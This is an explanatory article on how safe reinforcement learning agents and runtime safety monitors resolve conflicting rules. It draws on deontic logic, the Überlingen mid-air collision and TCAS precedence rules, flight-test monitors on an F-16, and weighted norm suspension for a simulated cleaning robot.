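# Norm conflicts in safe reinforcement learning and runtime safety monitors: how to decide which rule wins

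## How safety rules come to contradict each other

A norm conflict occurs when an agent cannot follow all the rules that apply to it. Such conflicts can arise whenever engineers give a learning system, or the monitor that watches it, more than one safety rule. For example, a delivery robot may have to keep its distance from people and also keep fire exits clear. If it is standing in an exit and a person blocks its way, it cannot clear the exit without getting too close to the person. A resolution method is a procedure for deciding which rule gives way, and two methods can make the same robot do opposite things in the same situation.

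Research on norm conflicts draws on two fields that developed separately. The learning agents and the techniques for keeping them safe come from reinforcement learning, while most of the theory of what a conflict is comes from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission.

### Learning agents, monitors and shields

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It takes an action, and its environment returns an observation of the new state and a numerical reward. Over many rounds, the agent learns a policy, a mapping from states to actions that earns as much reward as possible. The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines it by five items: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that state s′ follows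 when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

The agent has to try actions to find out what they do, and nothing in this scheme stops it from trying harmful ones. Methods that address this problem are called safe reinforcement learning. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into three groups: changing the reward so that safe actions receive more of it, adding a second function that counts costs, and blocking unsafe actions while the system runs. The version with costs is the constrained MDP, in which the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit d. Recent work such as *SGPC* (2026) still starts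 from it. A single cost function hides any conflict between rules, because whoever wrote the function has already converted every breach into the same unit.

A monitor is a component that watches a running system and reports or corrects breaches of a rule. It can do this without access to the system's reasoning, so the same monitor can be used with a neural network or a hand-written controller. A monitor that only reports leaves conflicts between rules to whoever reads the reports, but one that corrects breaches must replace the action it rejects. It therefore needs a way to choose an action when every available one breaks a rule.

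A shield is a monitor that blocks any action that could lead to a breach of a formal rule. Engineers compute it in advance from the rule and a model of the environment. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Its safety guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. If no safe action exists, engineers cannot compute a shield, and the practical solution, according to Könighofer and colleagues, is to lower the safety requirements if possible. Designers define a fallback action, such as braking or landing, in case the system still ends up in a state with no safe action.

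### Rules, and how to write them down

Norms come as obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Joyce (2020), in *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, illustrates all three with a shop worker who must come to work every weekday, must not disclose confidential information to other companies, and may take a day off if he has asked for it in advance. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something. Permissions differ from both because nobody can break them. In this literature they mostly serve as exceptions, as when the requested day off suspends the obligation to come to work.

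*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) distinguishes norms from the constraints that engineers usually impose. A norm describes ideal behaviour, which may differ from actual behaviour. An agent can break a norm, another norm can override it, and breaking it can bring further norms into force.

Many rules also concern time. Researchers express these in temporal logic, usually the linear temporal logic that Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. A formula in this logic is true or false of a whole sequence of states. "Always p" holds if p is true at every step from now on (the exit is always clear). "Eventually p" holds if p is true at some step (the parcel eventually reaches the front desk). "p until q" holds if q becomes true at some step and p is true at every step before that (the robot stays docked until its battery is full).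 "Always p" means the same as "not eventually not p", so either of the first two operators can define the other.

*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, 2022) proves that no formula of linear temporal logic can stand in for an obligation. For example, "always, the exit is clear" cannot stand in for the obligation to keep the exit clear. Suppose a formula were true of exactly those sequences that comply with the obligation to do p, and take one such sequence. The negation of the obligation, "you need not do p", is a permission, which nothing can violate, so the sequence complies with the negation too, and the negated formula must also be true of it. The sequence would then satisfy both a formula and its negation, which is impossible.

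Temporal logic can describe the violation of a rule. If the agent must do α whenever β holds, it breaks the rule when "eventually, β and not α" comes true. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) expresses rules this way and attaches a numerical punishment to each. This matters for conflicts because an agent that breaks one rule receives the punishment and can still try to follow the others.

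### What counts as a conflict

The definition that Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, take over from the logician Lou Goble is short:

Conflict(φ, ψ) ↔ Oφ ∧ Oψ ∧ ¬◇(φ ∧ ψ)

Here O means "it is obligatory that" and ◇ means "it is possible that" (in temporal logic, ◇ often means "eventually"). Two obligations conflict when both apply and the agent cannot fulfil both. This definition misses conflicts that arise only among three or more obligations. For example, someone with three errands may have time for any two but not all three, so the errands conflict although no two of them do. A broader definition covers any situation in which no available action, or no course of action, satisfies every rule that applies. Both definitions leave open what "possible" means, and the kinds of conflict differ largely in which meaning they use.

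Sometimes two rules contradict each other as written, because one requires what the other forbids. Joyce's shop worker must not disclose confidential information to other companies, but a later rule requires him to share information about a joint project with one of them. Anyone can find a conflict like this by comparing the rules.

More often, the rules are compatible as written and clash only in certain states. The same worker must answer the phone at once and attend to customers at the cash register, and these duties conflict only when the phone rings while a customer is waiting. Finding such cases requires a model of the situations that can arise.

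An agent can also reach a state where it has broken no rule yet but can no longer avoid breaking one. For example, a drone that must deliver its parcel and must not land outside a depot may have flown too far to reach either the customer or a depot on its remaining battery. Könighofer and colleagues call a state dangerous if the environment can force a breach from there whatever the agent does. A monitor that looks only one step ahead will reject the drone's landing, but the decision that could have prevented the problem came several minutes earlier.

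Chance can also make an agent break a rule, even when it has only one to follow. If gusts of wind give a drone one chance in a thousand of touching a building at each step, it has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand steps without contact and less than a one per cent chance of getting through five thousand. Over unlimited time, the probability of never touching a building is zero. Könighofer and colleagues therefore compute shields that cover a limited number of steps and tolerate a given level of risk. In their simulated delivery task, with shields that looked 20 steps ahead, an agent whose shield tolerated a risk of 3 or 5 per cent learned faster and earned more reward than one whose shield tolerated none, but it also broke the rule more often.

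Two authorities, or two monitors, can give opposite orders. For example, an air traffic controller tells a pilot to descend while a device in the cockpit signals the pilot to climb. Each order may be sensible on its own, and each source may lack information about the other's order.

Finally, there are contrary-to-duty rules, which specify what to do once somebody has broken another rule. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) uses the stock example of regulations for holiday cottages: there must be no dog, and if there is a dog there must be a fence. An owner with a dog has broken the first rule but can still obey the second by building a fence. If the regulations also ban fences, the ban contradicts the second rule once there is a dog, unless it applies only to cottages without one.

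### Why joining the rules with "and" fails

One way to give an agent several rules is to join them into a single requirement, "keep rule one and rule two and rule three", and have it look for the policy most likely to satisfy them all. Existing methods do this well when the rules are compatible, but when the rules conflict, the highest achievable probability can be zero. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that every policy then achieves the maximum, so the method has no basis for choosing among them. A robot that blocks the exit for a second scores the same as one that blocks it all day and also runs into people.

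The same problem is worse in logic, where a single conflict can make every action obligatory. Suppose an agent must do a and must also not do a. Doing a makes "a or b" true for any b, so by ordinary principles "a or b" is obligatory. But not-a is also obligatory, and "a or b" together with not-a implies b, so b is obligatory too, even if b is flooding the building. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012) call this principle deontic explosion, and they count a logic as tolerant of conflicts only if it does not validate the principle.

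Standard deontic logic cannot represent conflicting obligations without contradiction, because it contains an axiom that if A is obligatory, not-A is not obligatory. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) remark in *Deontic Logic* that the first systems of deontic logic all ruled conflicts out, which makes them unsuitable for analysing how people reason with norms. McNamara (2010) adds in *Supplement to Deontic Logic* that the standard system cannot distinguish between having two conflicting obligations and having an obligation to bring about something logically impossible.

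Logicians can prevent conflicting obligations from implying that everything is obligatory, but doing so weakens principles that otherwise look self-evident, such as "ought implies can". Kasenberg and Scheutz instead ask which set of rules the agent can still keep in each situation. If two obligations conflict and one is stronger, the agent may drop the weaker one. If several rules rank equally, numerical weights determine which to keep.

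Contrary-to-duty rules, which apply once another rule has been broken, are awkward to formalize. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes how sets of sentences that sound consistent in English become inconsistent when translated into standard deontic logic. In temporal logic, joining such a rule to the original one with "and" has no effect, because anyone who fully obeys "do not kill" already satisfies "if you kill, kill gently".

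In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues joined two rules into one requirement for a simulated merchant who travels through a forest to market. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, and if it enters one, it must negotiate with the bandits by handing over its goods. The joined requirement reduced to "never be in danger". Since every way out of the merchant's home area led through danger, the merchant could not set off. Dropping the first rule also failed, because the best route then led through both dangerous areas.

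The 2024 restraining bolts paper kept the two rules separate and gave each its own penalty, 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to negotiate. The merchant then crossed the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, gave up its goods there, and went around the second even though more resources lay that way. The penalty sizes were found by trial and error.

### A robot in a doorway

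In this invented example, what the robot should do depends on the resolution method. A delivery robot has stopped in the doorway of a fire exit, and a person is standing just outside. One rule requires the robot to stay at least one metre from people, and a breach scores one point for every ten centimetres too close. Another requires it to keep fire exits clear, and a breach scores one point for every second of obstruction. The robot can wait ten seconds until the person leaves, or edge past at a distance of ninety centimetres.

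| Action | Breach of the distance rule | Breach of the exit rule | Total with weights 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in the doorway | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Edge past the person | 1 | 0 | 5 |

If the designers penalise breaches with a weight of 5 for distance and 1 for the exit, the penalty is 5 × 0 + 1 × 10 = 10 for waiting and 5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 5 for edging past, so the robot edges past. If the person were about to leave in four seconds, the penalty for waiting would be 4 and the robot would wait. Weights are attractive because they let the decision depend on circumstances, but they mean nothing apart from the units. If an engineer measures distance in centimetres without adjusting the weight, the penalty for edging past becomes 50 and the robot waits in the first case too.

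If the designers rank the distance rule first, the exit rule counts only between options equally good on distance, so the robot waits. It would wait even if the person stood there for an hour, because no amount of obstruction can outweigh ten centimetres of distance. Neufeld and colleagues also warn that when some risk of breaking the top rule is always present, an agent with a strict ranking may ignore its lower rules and its actual task to reduce that risk slightly. If every movement carried a small chance of coming too close to somebody, a robot with this ranking would have reason never to leave the doorway.

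The ranking needs a basis, and Joyce lists three traditional ones from law: the rule from the higher authority wins, the later rule wins, or the more specific rule wins. These can give different answers. Suppose the exit rule comes from the fire code, and the company that runs the robot wrote the distance rule last week. The robot should edge past if the higher authority wins, but wait if the later rule wins.

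Suppose next that two monitors check the robot's actions, one for each rule, and either can veto an action. The distance monitor blocks edging past and the exit monitor blocks waiting. With no permitted action left, the robot falls back on its emergency behaviour, which is to stop. It therefore stands in the doorway, as the exit monitor was meant to prevent, without anyone having weighed the exit rule against the distance rule.

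The answer changes again if the designers add an exception that lets the robot pass closer than a metre to clear an exit while a fire alarm is sounding. The distance rule then doesn't apply during an alarm, so the robot passes even under the strict ranking and even with both vetoes in place. When there is no alarm, the original conflict remains. Joyce quotes an example with the same pattern from the philosopher John Horty, in which one should not eat with one's fingers, but asparagus is eaten with the fingers. The specific rule suspends the general one only for asparagus.

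A designer might also let prohibitions override obligations. The robot must *not* come within a metre and *must* keep the exit clear, so it waits. But this result depends on how the rules are phrased. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so the designer could equally write "keep the exit clear" as "do not block the exit". Both rules would then be prohibitions, and neither would take priority.

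The ways of settling such a case come down to six:

- Put a price on each breach, add up the prices and take the cheapest action.
- Rank the rules, and look at a lower one only when the options are equally good on all the higher ones.
- Allow exceptions, so that a stronger or more specific rule suspends a general one in the cases it covers.
- Let the prohibition win, and refrain whenever one rule demands an act that another forbids.
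- Remove the conflict beforehand, by rewriting the rules or by keeping the system out of the states where they clash.
- Ask a person, and choose with care where the robot stands while it waits for the reply.

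## The Überlingen air collision and the order of authority among aircraft safety systems

When a pilot receives two opposite orders, aviation rules require the pilot to follow the higher-ranked source rather than weigh one danger against the other. On 1 July 2002, two crews followed different sources, and their aircraft collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people aboard.

A Tupolev Tu-154 was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both carried a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a monitor that works independently of ground equipment and orders the pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft comes dangerously close. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the last minutes from flight recorders,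 radio and radar recordings, and a memory chip from the Tu-154's TCAS computer.

### The last fifty seconds

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at a right angle, and a control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. A single controller was working there at two desks while his colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. Technicians were changing the computer system, so he had no direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres and no visual alert for converging aircraft, which would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not get through by telephone. The Zurich controller was busy with a delayed Airbus approaching another airport.

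At 21:34:42 Universal Time, TCAS warned both crews of nearby traffic when the aircraft were ten nautical miles (18 kilometres) apart. Seven seconds later the controller told the Tu-154 to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. He spoke for almost eight seconds, and the Tu-154's captain ordered the descent before the message ended. At 21:34:56, just as the pilot flying the Tu-154 pushed the control column forward, TCAS ordered the Tu-154 to climb and the Boeing to descend.

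The Boeing's captain, alone at the controls while his copilot was in the lavatory, began descending within about two seconds. In the Tu-154, a copilot with no assigned duty on this flight pointed out that TCAS had issued a climb instruction. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying pulled the column back for about three seconds, then pushed it forward again after the controller repeated his instruction. The controller added that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was ahead to the left, and then turned back to the Airbus.

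At 21:35:10 the Boeing's TCAS issued a command to descend faster, and the crew followed it. At 21:35:19 they reported a "TCAS descent" to Zurich, but the controller did not notice the message. At 21:35:24 the Tu-154's TCAS issued a command to climb faster. The copilot again remarked on the command, but the aircraft kept descending. The two aircraft collided at 21:35:32, at 34,890 feet.

### How two workable plans produced a collision

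A TCAS unit interrogates the transponders of the aircraft around it, tracks their distance, altitude and vertical speed, and recalculates every second the time left until the closest point of approach. At this altitude it issues a warning when 48 seconds remain and an order, officially a resolution advisory, when 35 remain. The orders concern only climbing and descending. If both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate through their transponders so that one order is to climb and the other to descend. The Boeing was ordered to descend because it was about 50 feet lower and the logic avoids making flight paths cross.

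The calculation assumes that each pilot reacts within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. Two aircraft that do this in opposite directions move apart by 50 feet every second. Specialists at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the first pair of orders would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them accurately.

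That guarantee holds only if both crews follow their orders. The two TCAS units coordinate with each other but not with the controller, and neither can predict whether the other crew will obey its unit or the controller. According to the BFU, the Boeing's crew reacted correctly, but this meant descending at almost the same rate as the Tu-154.

The controller's instruction came too late to preserve the prescribed separation, but it could also have prevented the collision. The Tu-154 had descended about 1,100 feet by impact, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at its assigned altitude. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

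If a crew disobeys, TCAS can reverse its orders, telling the aircraft it had told to climb to descend, and the other to climb. To keep the orders from flipping back and forth, the designers allowed a reversal only under several conditions, one of which is that the aircraft have already swapped places vertically by more than 100 feet. The Tu-154 and the Boeing were descending at nearly the same rate, less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS did not reverse its orders. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, it produced a reversal with enough separation, provided that the Boeing's crew obeyed the new order.

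### Conflicting rules about conflicting orders

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes the standards that national rules and company manuals draw on. The BFU compared these documents and found them incomplete and partly contradictory.

| Document in force in July 2002 | Rule on a TCAS order |
|---|---|
| ICAO rules of the air (Annex 2) | A pilot may depart from the right-of-way rules to follow it |
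| ICAO procedures for pilots (PANS-OPS) | TCAS assists pilots, who keep full authority over how to resolve a traffic conflict |
| ICAO technical standards (Annex 10) | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring against it |
| ICAO training objectives of 1997 | Pilots should follow it if the controller's instruction conflicts with it |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | Pilots must follow it, but the system is a "backup" to air traffic control |
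| Tu-154 operations manual | The controller's instructions are the most important protection, but manoeuvring against a TCAS order is prohibited |
| Boeing operator's manual | Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction |

One sentence in the 1997 training objectives covered exactly the situation in the Tu-154's cockpit, and ICAO (2002) repeated it in a letter to member states after the crash. But that sentence was in an attachment on training, while the main procedures for pilots left the choice to their judgement. The ban on manoeuvring against a TCAS order was also clear, but the BFU criticised its placement in a volume of mostly technical specifications. A crew in this position could not follow both statements in the Tu-154's own manual, because continuing to descend obeyed the controller but broke the ban on manoeuvring against TCAS.

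Controllers also had a rule not to interfere with an aircraft's flight path once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. The rule depended on a radio message, because no automatic link sent TCAS orders to the ground. At Überlingen, the message came from the other aircraft 23 seconds after the order, and the controller missed it.

The BFU offers three possible reasons for the Tu-154 captain's decision: he trusted controllers, he doubted that TCAS entitled him to depart from an instruction, or he did not know that the other aircraft would normally receive the complementary order. The crew had taken a TCAS course but had never practised in a simulator. Russia's published rules also required a pilot who saw another aircraft on his left at the same level to descend, as the Tu-154 did, though the BFU does not list this rule among the reasons. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS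 if the controller had not spoken first. If so, they followed the controller because his instruction came first.

The investigators named two immediate causes, the controller's late instruction and the descent against the TCAS order. They counted the contradictory rules and the staffing in Zurich among the systemic causes. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, agreed that most of the recommendations followed from these causes, but criticised the investigators for saying so little about risk assessment before the technical work that deprived the controller of his aids. His objection points to a limit on what a better precedence rule could achieve. Such a rule would help a crew that already had two opposite orders, but a working alert or telephone line might have made the second order unnecessary.

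### The TCAS order wins

On 31 January 2001, before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines aircraft, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 with 677 people aboard, nearly collided over Japan although both had received correct TCAS orders (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*). ICAO found that in both events a controller's instruction contradicted a TCAS order and a crew manoeuvred against that order.

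On 30 August 2002 ICAO asked states to urgently ensure that their aviation documents stressed compliance with TCAS orders. It explained that a controller may unintentionally contradict a TCAS order without knowing it has been issued, and that a crew that moves against its order may fly into an aircraft whose crew is following the complementary one. On 1 October the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS orders, whether a contrary instruction came before, during or after the order. ICAO's Council approved amended procedures for use from 2003.

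Under the amended text, ICAO requires pilots to respond to a TCAS order immediately, to follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and not to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* makes the same duties binding law in Britain. ACAS is ICAO's general name for systems such as TCAS.

One reason to rank TCAS above the controller is that its information is more current. The radar picture in Zurich was renewed every twelve seconds, and the Boeing's descent became visible on it only eight seconds before the collision. According to safety advice to pilots reported by FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, radar updates are slower and less accurate than those of TCAS, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The BFU adds that TCAS is the last line of defence and issues an order only when other protections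 have failed or are not working well enough. A rule that put the controller first would disable this defence in the situations it was built for.

The new rule has exceptions. Stall, windshear (a sudden change in the wind) and ground proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS, and a pilot need not follow a TCAS order that would endanger the aircraft. Several older documents also let pilots disregard an order once they had visually identified the other aircraft, but ICAO now warns that they may be looking at the wrong one and that visual impressions can be misleading, particularly at night.

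Designers also limit TCAS near the ground, where its orders could conflict with a ground warning. According to the Tu-154 manual, the system gives no order to descend faster below 1,450 feet above the ground, and it gives a descending aircraft no climb or descend orders below 900 feet. These limits prevent some conflicts, so the precedence rule is needed less often.

A fixed order of authority lets a crew act within seconds, without comparing risks it cannot measure. The accident shows how much this depends on all crews using the same order. Even a shared rule that put controllers first would probably have kept these two aircraft apart, with the Tu-154 descending and the Boeing holding its assigned altitude. But a shared order is not enough if the assumptions behind the top-ranked system fail. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, and its paired instructions protect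 both aircraft only if neither crew flies opposite to its instruction.

### Nested monitors on an experimental aircraft

TCAS issues instructions, but the pilots fly the aircraft. On some experimental aircraft, several monitors supervise the same flight and act on the controls directly, an approach engineers call run-time assurance.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, analysed the hazards of a proposed flight test before anyone had built the system. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning would steer an aircraft into formation with a human-piloted one, while three monitors supervised the network.

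The first monitor is a filter meant to prevent collisions and breaches of geofences, which are virtual boundaries around permitted airspace. If the network's command is safe, the filter lets it through. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest command that satisfies the limits. The second, the envelope protection monitor, checks quantities such as airspeed, angle of attack and load on the airframe. When one of them passes its limit, the monitor switches off both the network and the filter and hands control to a safety pilot on board. The safety pilot, who is the third monitor, can take over at any time and has final authority over the safety of the flight.

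Hobbs and colleagues order the three by nesting their thresholds. The filter must stay within the envelope monitor's limits and, for collisions and geofences, the safety pilot's. The envelope monitor's limits are narrower than what the aircraft can withstand, which leaves the pilot room to recover. In an invented example, the filter might never command more than 4 g (four times the force of gravity), while the envelope monitor trips at 5 g and the airframe can withstand 9 g. The monitor with the least authority then acts first, and the others act only if it fails.

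If the thresholds were reversed, the filter might command a hard turn to avoid the lead aircraft, and the turn might trip the envelope monitor, which would switch the filter off mid-turn. The pilot would then take over an aircraft on a collision course, even though each monitor had enforced its own rule correctly.

Nesting works for limits that differ in degree, but it cannot reconcile different instructions from two people. Hobbs and colleagues warn that placing two systems at the same level of a control hierarchy can reveal a design flaw in which nobody has specified how to reconcile their orders. In the proposed test, the ground station, the lead pilot and the crew of the supervised aircraft can each stop the test on safety grounds. Because they all have the same power to stop it, none can use that power to contradict another.

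The analysis treats some rules as too weak for a monitor to enforce. For instance, the aircraft should stay out of its leader's turbulent wake, and when close it should fly no higher than the leader, so that the safety pilot can keep the leader in sight. Crossing the wake quickly may do no harm, but staying in it can wear out the aircraft or cause a loss of control. The neural network learns these rules during training and the safety pilot watches for breaches, but no automatic system blocks them.

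A nested design is also vulnerable to a fault that affects several layers at once. Hobbs and colleagues list the loss of GPS as a possible cause of both coming too close to another aircraft and leaving the permitted airspace. Losing GPS could therefore disable both functions of the filter and leave the safety pilot as the only protection against either danger. Their scenarios also include a pilot who is overloaded, disoriented or unconscious from high g-forces. The study provides design requirements but no flight data on whether the arrangement works.

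### Combining limits on an F-16

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports flight data for a related system, a filter called Guardrails. The team installed it on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 that Hobbs and colleagues had considered for their own test. Between 9 and 20 September 2024, the team completed 14 test points in five flights, with a human pilot who tried to break the limits. The limits were a load between 0.2 and 4 g, an altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and a geofence, tested separately and in combination.

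To combine limits, Guardrails computes a margin for each one, a number that is positive while the aircraft keeps the limit and negative once it has broken it. For the altitude floor, the margin is the height above the floor. The smallest margin then stands for all of them:

h(x) = min { h₁(x), h₂(x), …, hₙ(x) }

If this number is positive, the aircraft is within every limit. The method needs no weights or ranking, because the limit closest to a breach governs, but the margins must share a sensible scale. Singletary and colleagues expressed the geofence margin as a time to collision. A different scale could change which limit counts as closest, but it could not hide a breach.

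A positive margin now does not mean that the aircraft can still avoid a breach later, so Guardrails also predicts what would happen if it began a backup manoeuvre at once. The manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. Turning takes the aircraft away from the geofence, and staying level keeps it between floor and ceiling, so a single manoeuvre protects both kinds of limit. As the predicted margin shrinks, the filter mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands:

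command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The value of λ is close to 0 far from any limit and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup manoeuvre still works. The underlying theory of control barrier functions guarantees that an aircraft starting inside this region stays there, as long as it behaves like the model.

Guardrails handles the load limit differently, by capping the commanded load at 4 g for both the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. The load limit therefore implicitly takes priority over the geofence. A level turn at a bank angle φ requires a load of 1/cos φ, which is 2 g at 60 degrees and about 3.9 g at 75 degrees. If an aircraft were so close to the geofence that only a tighter level turn could keep it from crossing, the cap would rule that turn out. The filter has to start the turn early enough to prevent this.

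In one test, the pilot flew at the geofence in a shallow descent to reach the fence and the altitude floor at about the same time. Guardrails banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees and raised its nose, keeping it clear of both. In another test, with all three limits active, the pilot flew at the geofence twice and pulled up hard at the floor. The filter turned the aircraft away from the fence and allowed the pull-up, but limited the commanded load to 4 g.

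The aircraft kept the geofence and altitude limits in every test that Singletary and colleagues describe. The measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real control surfaces respond in a more complicated way than the model assumes. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the pilot pushed against the filter. Stronger intervention would reduce the bobbing but take more control away from the pilot, which the team did not want. The model also omits wind and leaves airspeed uncontrolled, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly.

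These results are good evidence that one filter can enforce several compatible limits on a fast aircraft. They are weaker evidence about norm conflicts, because a single backup manoeuvre could keep the aircraft within both the altitude limits and the geofence. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding protection against collisions with nearby aircraft, with its own evasive manoeuvre. A turn away from the geofence could then lead towards another aircraft, and the designers would have to decide which manoeuvre takes precedence.

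## A cleaning robot that puts a price on each broken rule

The filter on the F-16 could keep both the altitude limits and the geofence with one manoeuvre, so nobody had to decide how serious a breach of either would be. In 2018 Kasenberg and Scheutz did assign weights to breaches, for a simulated vacuum cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. When the robot cannot keep every rule, it chooses the option whose breaches have the lowest weight.

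### Minimum-violation planning

The method grew out of minimum-violation planning, a branch of robotics concerned with finding the route that breaks the rules least when no route follows them all. The usual example is a car whose lane is blocked, so it must either cross into the other lane or never reach its destination.

Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, gave each rule a reward and searched for the route with the highest total. A route earned the reward only if it satisfied the rule throughout, so five seconds in the wrong lane lost as much reward as a whole journey there. Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, based the penalty on the duration of the breach instead. Their algorithm finds the least time that must be deleted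 from the journey for the remainder to obey the rule, then multiplies that time by the rule's priority. If lane-keeping has priority 2, five seconds in the wrong lane add a penalty of 10. They added penalties only within a class of comparable rules and ranked the classes strictly, so a designer could rank collisions above lane-keeping to ensure that no reduction in lane-keeping penalties would outweigh a collision.

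Both methods assume that each action has only one possible result. For MDPs, where an action's result depends partly on chance, Tůmová and colleagues cited an earlier method that rewarded each specification in proportion to the probability of satisfying it. Kasenberg and Scheutz adapted the penalty for each moment a rule is broken to work in MDPs, and applied it to moral and social norms. They knew of no earlier work that used temporal logic directly to represent such norms in an MDP.

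Planners still use weighted sums. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) lists them alongside complete and partial rankings as current ways of setting priorities, though its own method uses a strict ranking.

### Keeping and suspending a norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz gave the robot four norms, each with a weight.

| Norm | Weight | Cost of suspending it for ever |
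|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 | 100 |
| Avoid damage to the robot | 200 | 20,000 |
| Avoid injury to people | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 | 500 |

The last column follows from the discount factor γ, which they set at 0.99. The penalty for a breach t steps ahead is its weight times 0.99ᵗ, so the total penalty for a breach at every step forever is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 times the weight.

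The software first turns each norm into an automaton, a machine with a few internal states that checks at every step which facts are true. The cleaning norm needs only two states, "intact" and "broken". A dirty room moves the automaton from intact to broken, where it stays.

At every step the robot chooses a physical action, such as vacuuming or moving north, and also chooses "keep" or "suspend" for each norm. If it keeps a norm, the automaton reads the step as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton skips the step and stays in its current state, and the robot pays the norm's weight. The total is

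cost = Σ γᵗ × (sum of the weights of the norms suspended at step t)

Penalizing each broken norm lets the robot compare policies when none can keep all the norms. The penalty is about 3 for leaving a room dirty for three steps and 100 for leaving it dirty forever.

The robot plans on a combined model whose states record the situation in the rooms and the state of every automaton. The algorithm searches for regions of this model where the robot can remain forever without leaving any norm permanently broken. It calculates the lowest expected cost of staying in each region, and then the lowest-cost way to reach one from everywhere else. It does this by value iteration, which guesses the cost of each state and then repeatedly corrects the guess using the costs of the states that can follow. The robot needs to run this calculation only once, before it starts to move.

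The behaviour with the lowest penalty inside a region may skip a state that a norm requires the robot to keep revisiting. Taking an occasional random action prevents this but adds a small penalty. In practice, Kasenberg and Scheutz discarded the actions with higher penalties and searched for regions again, which solved the problem in every domain they tried.

The robot also has to choose "keep" or "suspend" before it knows what will happen. It may keep the cleaning norm in a clean room just as the person drops crumbs on the floor. The automaton would then stay in its broken state, and the robot would have nothing to gain from cleaning again. At each step, the robot therefore reassigns "keep" and "suspend" to its past steps, choosing the assignment with the lowest sum of past and expected future penalties. The step when the crumbs fell becomes a suspension with a penalty of one point, the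 automaton counts as intact, and the robot goes to pick up the crumbs.

### A puddle, broken glass and a phone call

In the simulation, the person has a one-in-eight chance of changing rooms at each step and, in most scenarios, a one-in-five chance of making a mess. When the robot has only the cleaning norm, it cannot always follow that norm, because new messes appear and its battery runs down. It vacuums for as long as it can, then suspends the norm to recharge, because if the battery ran out, it could never clean again.

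In the next scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps. The penalty for waiting is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.97 and the penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room meanwhile, the robot goes there and cleans it up.

Broken glass does not evaporate, and it injures the person each time they enter the room. In this scenario the robot cannot warn anyone. The penalty for ignoring the glass for a single step is at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001, while the penalty for the damage from vacuuming it is 200, so the robot vacuums it up.

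In the last scenario the robot can give a warning, after which the person can enter the room safely, but the person may be on the phone. The robot needs one step to reach the person, and there is a probability of 0.8 that the call will still be going on. If the robot gives the warning and then leaves the glass where it is for ever, it pays

5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 3.96 + 100 = 103.96

This is less than the 200 for vacuuming and the 5,001 for doing nothing. The robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

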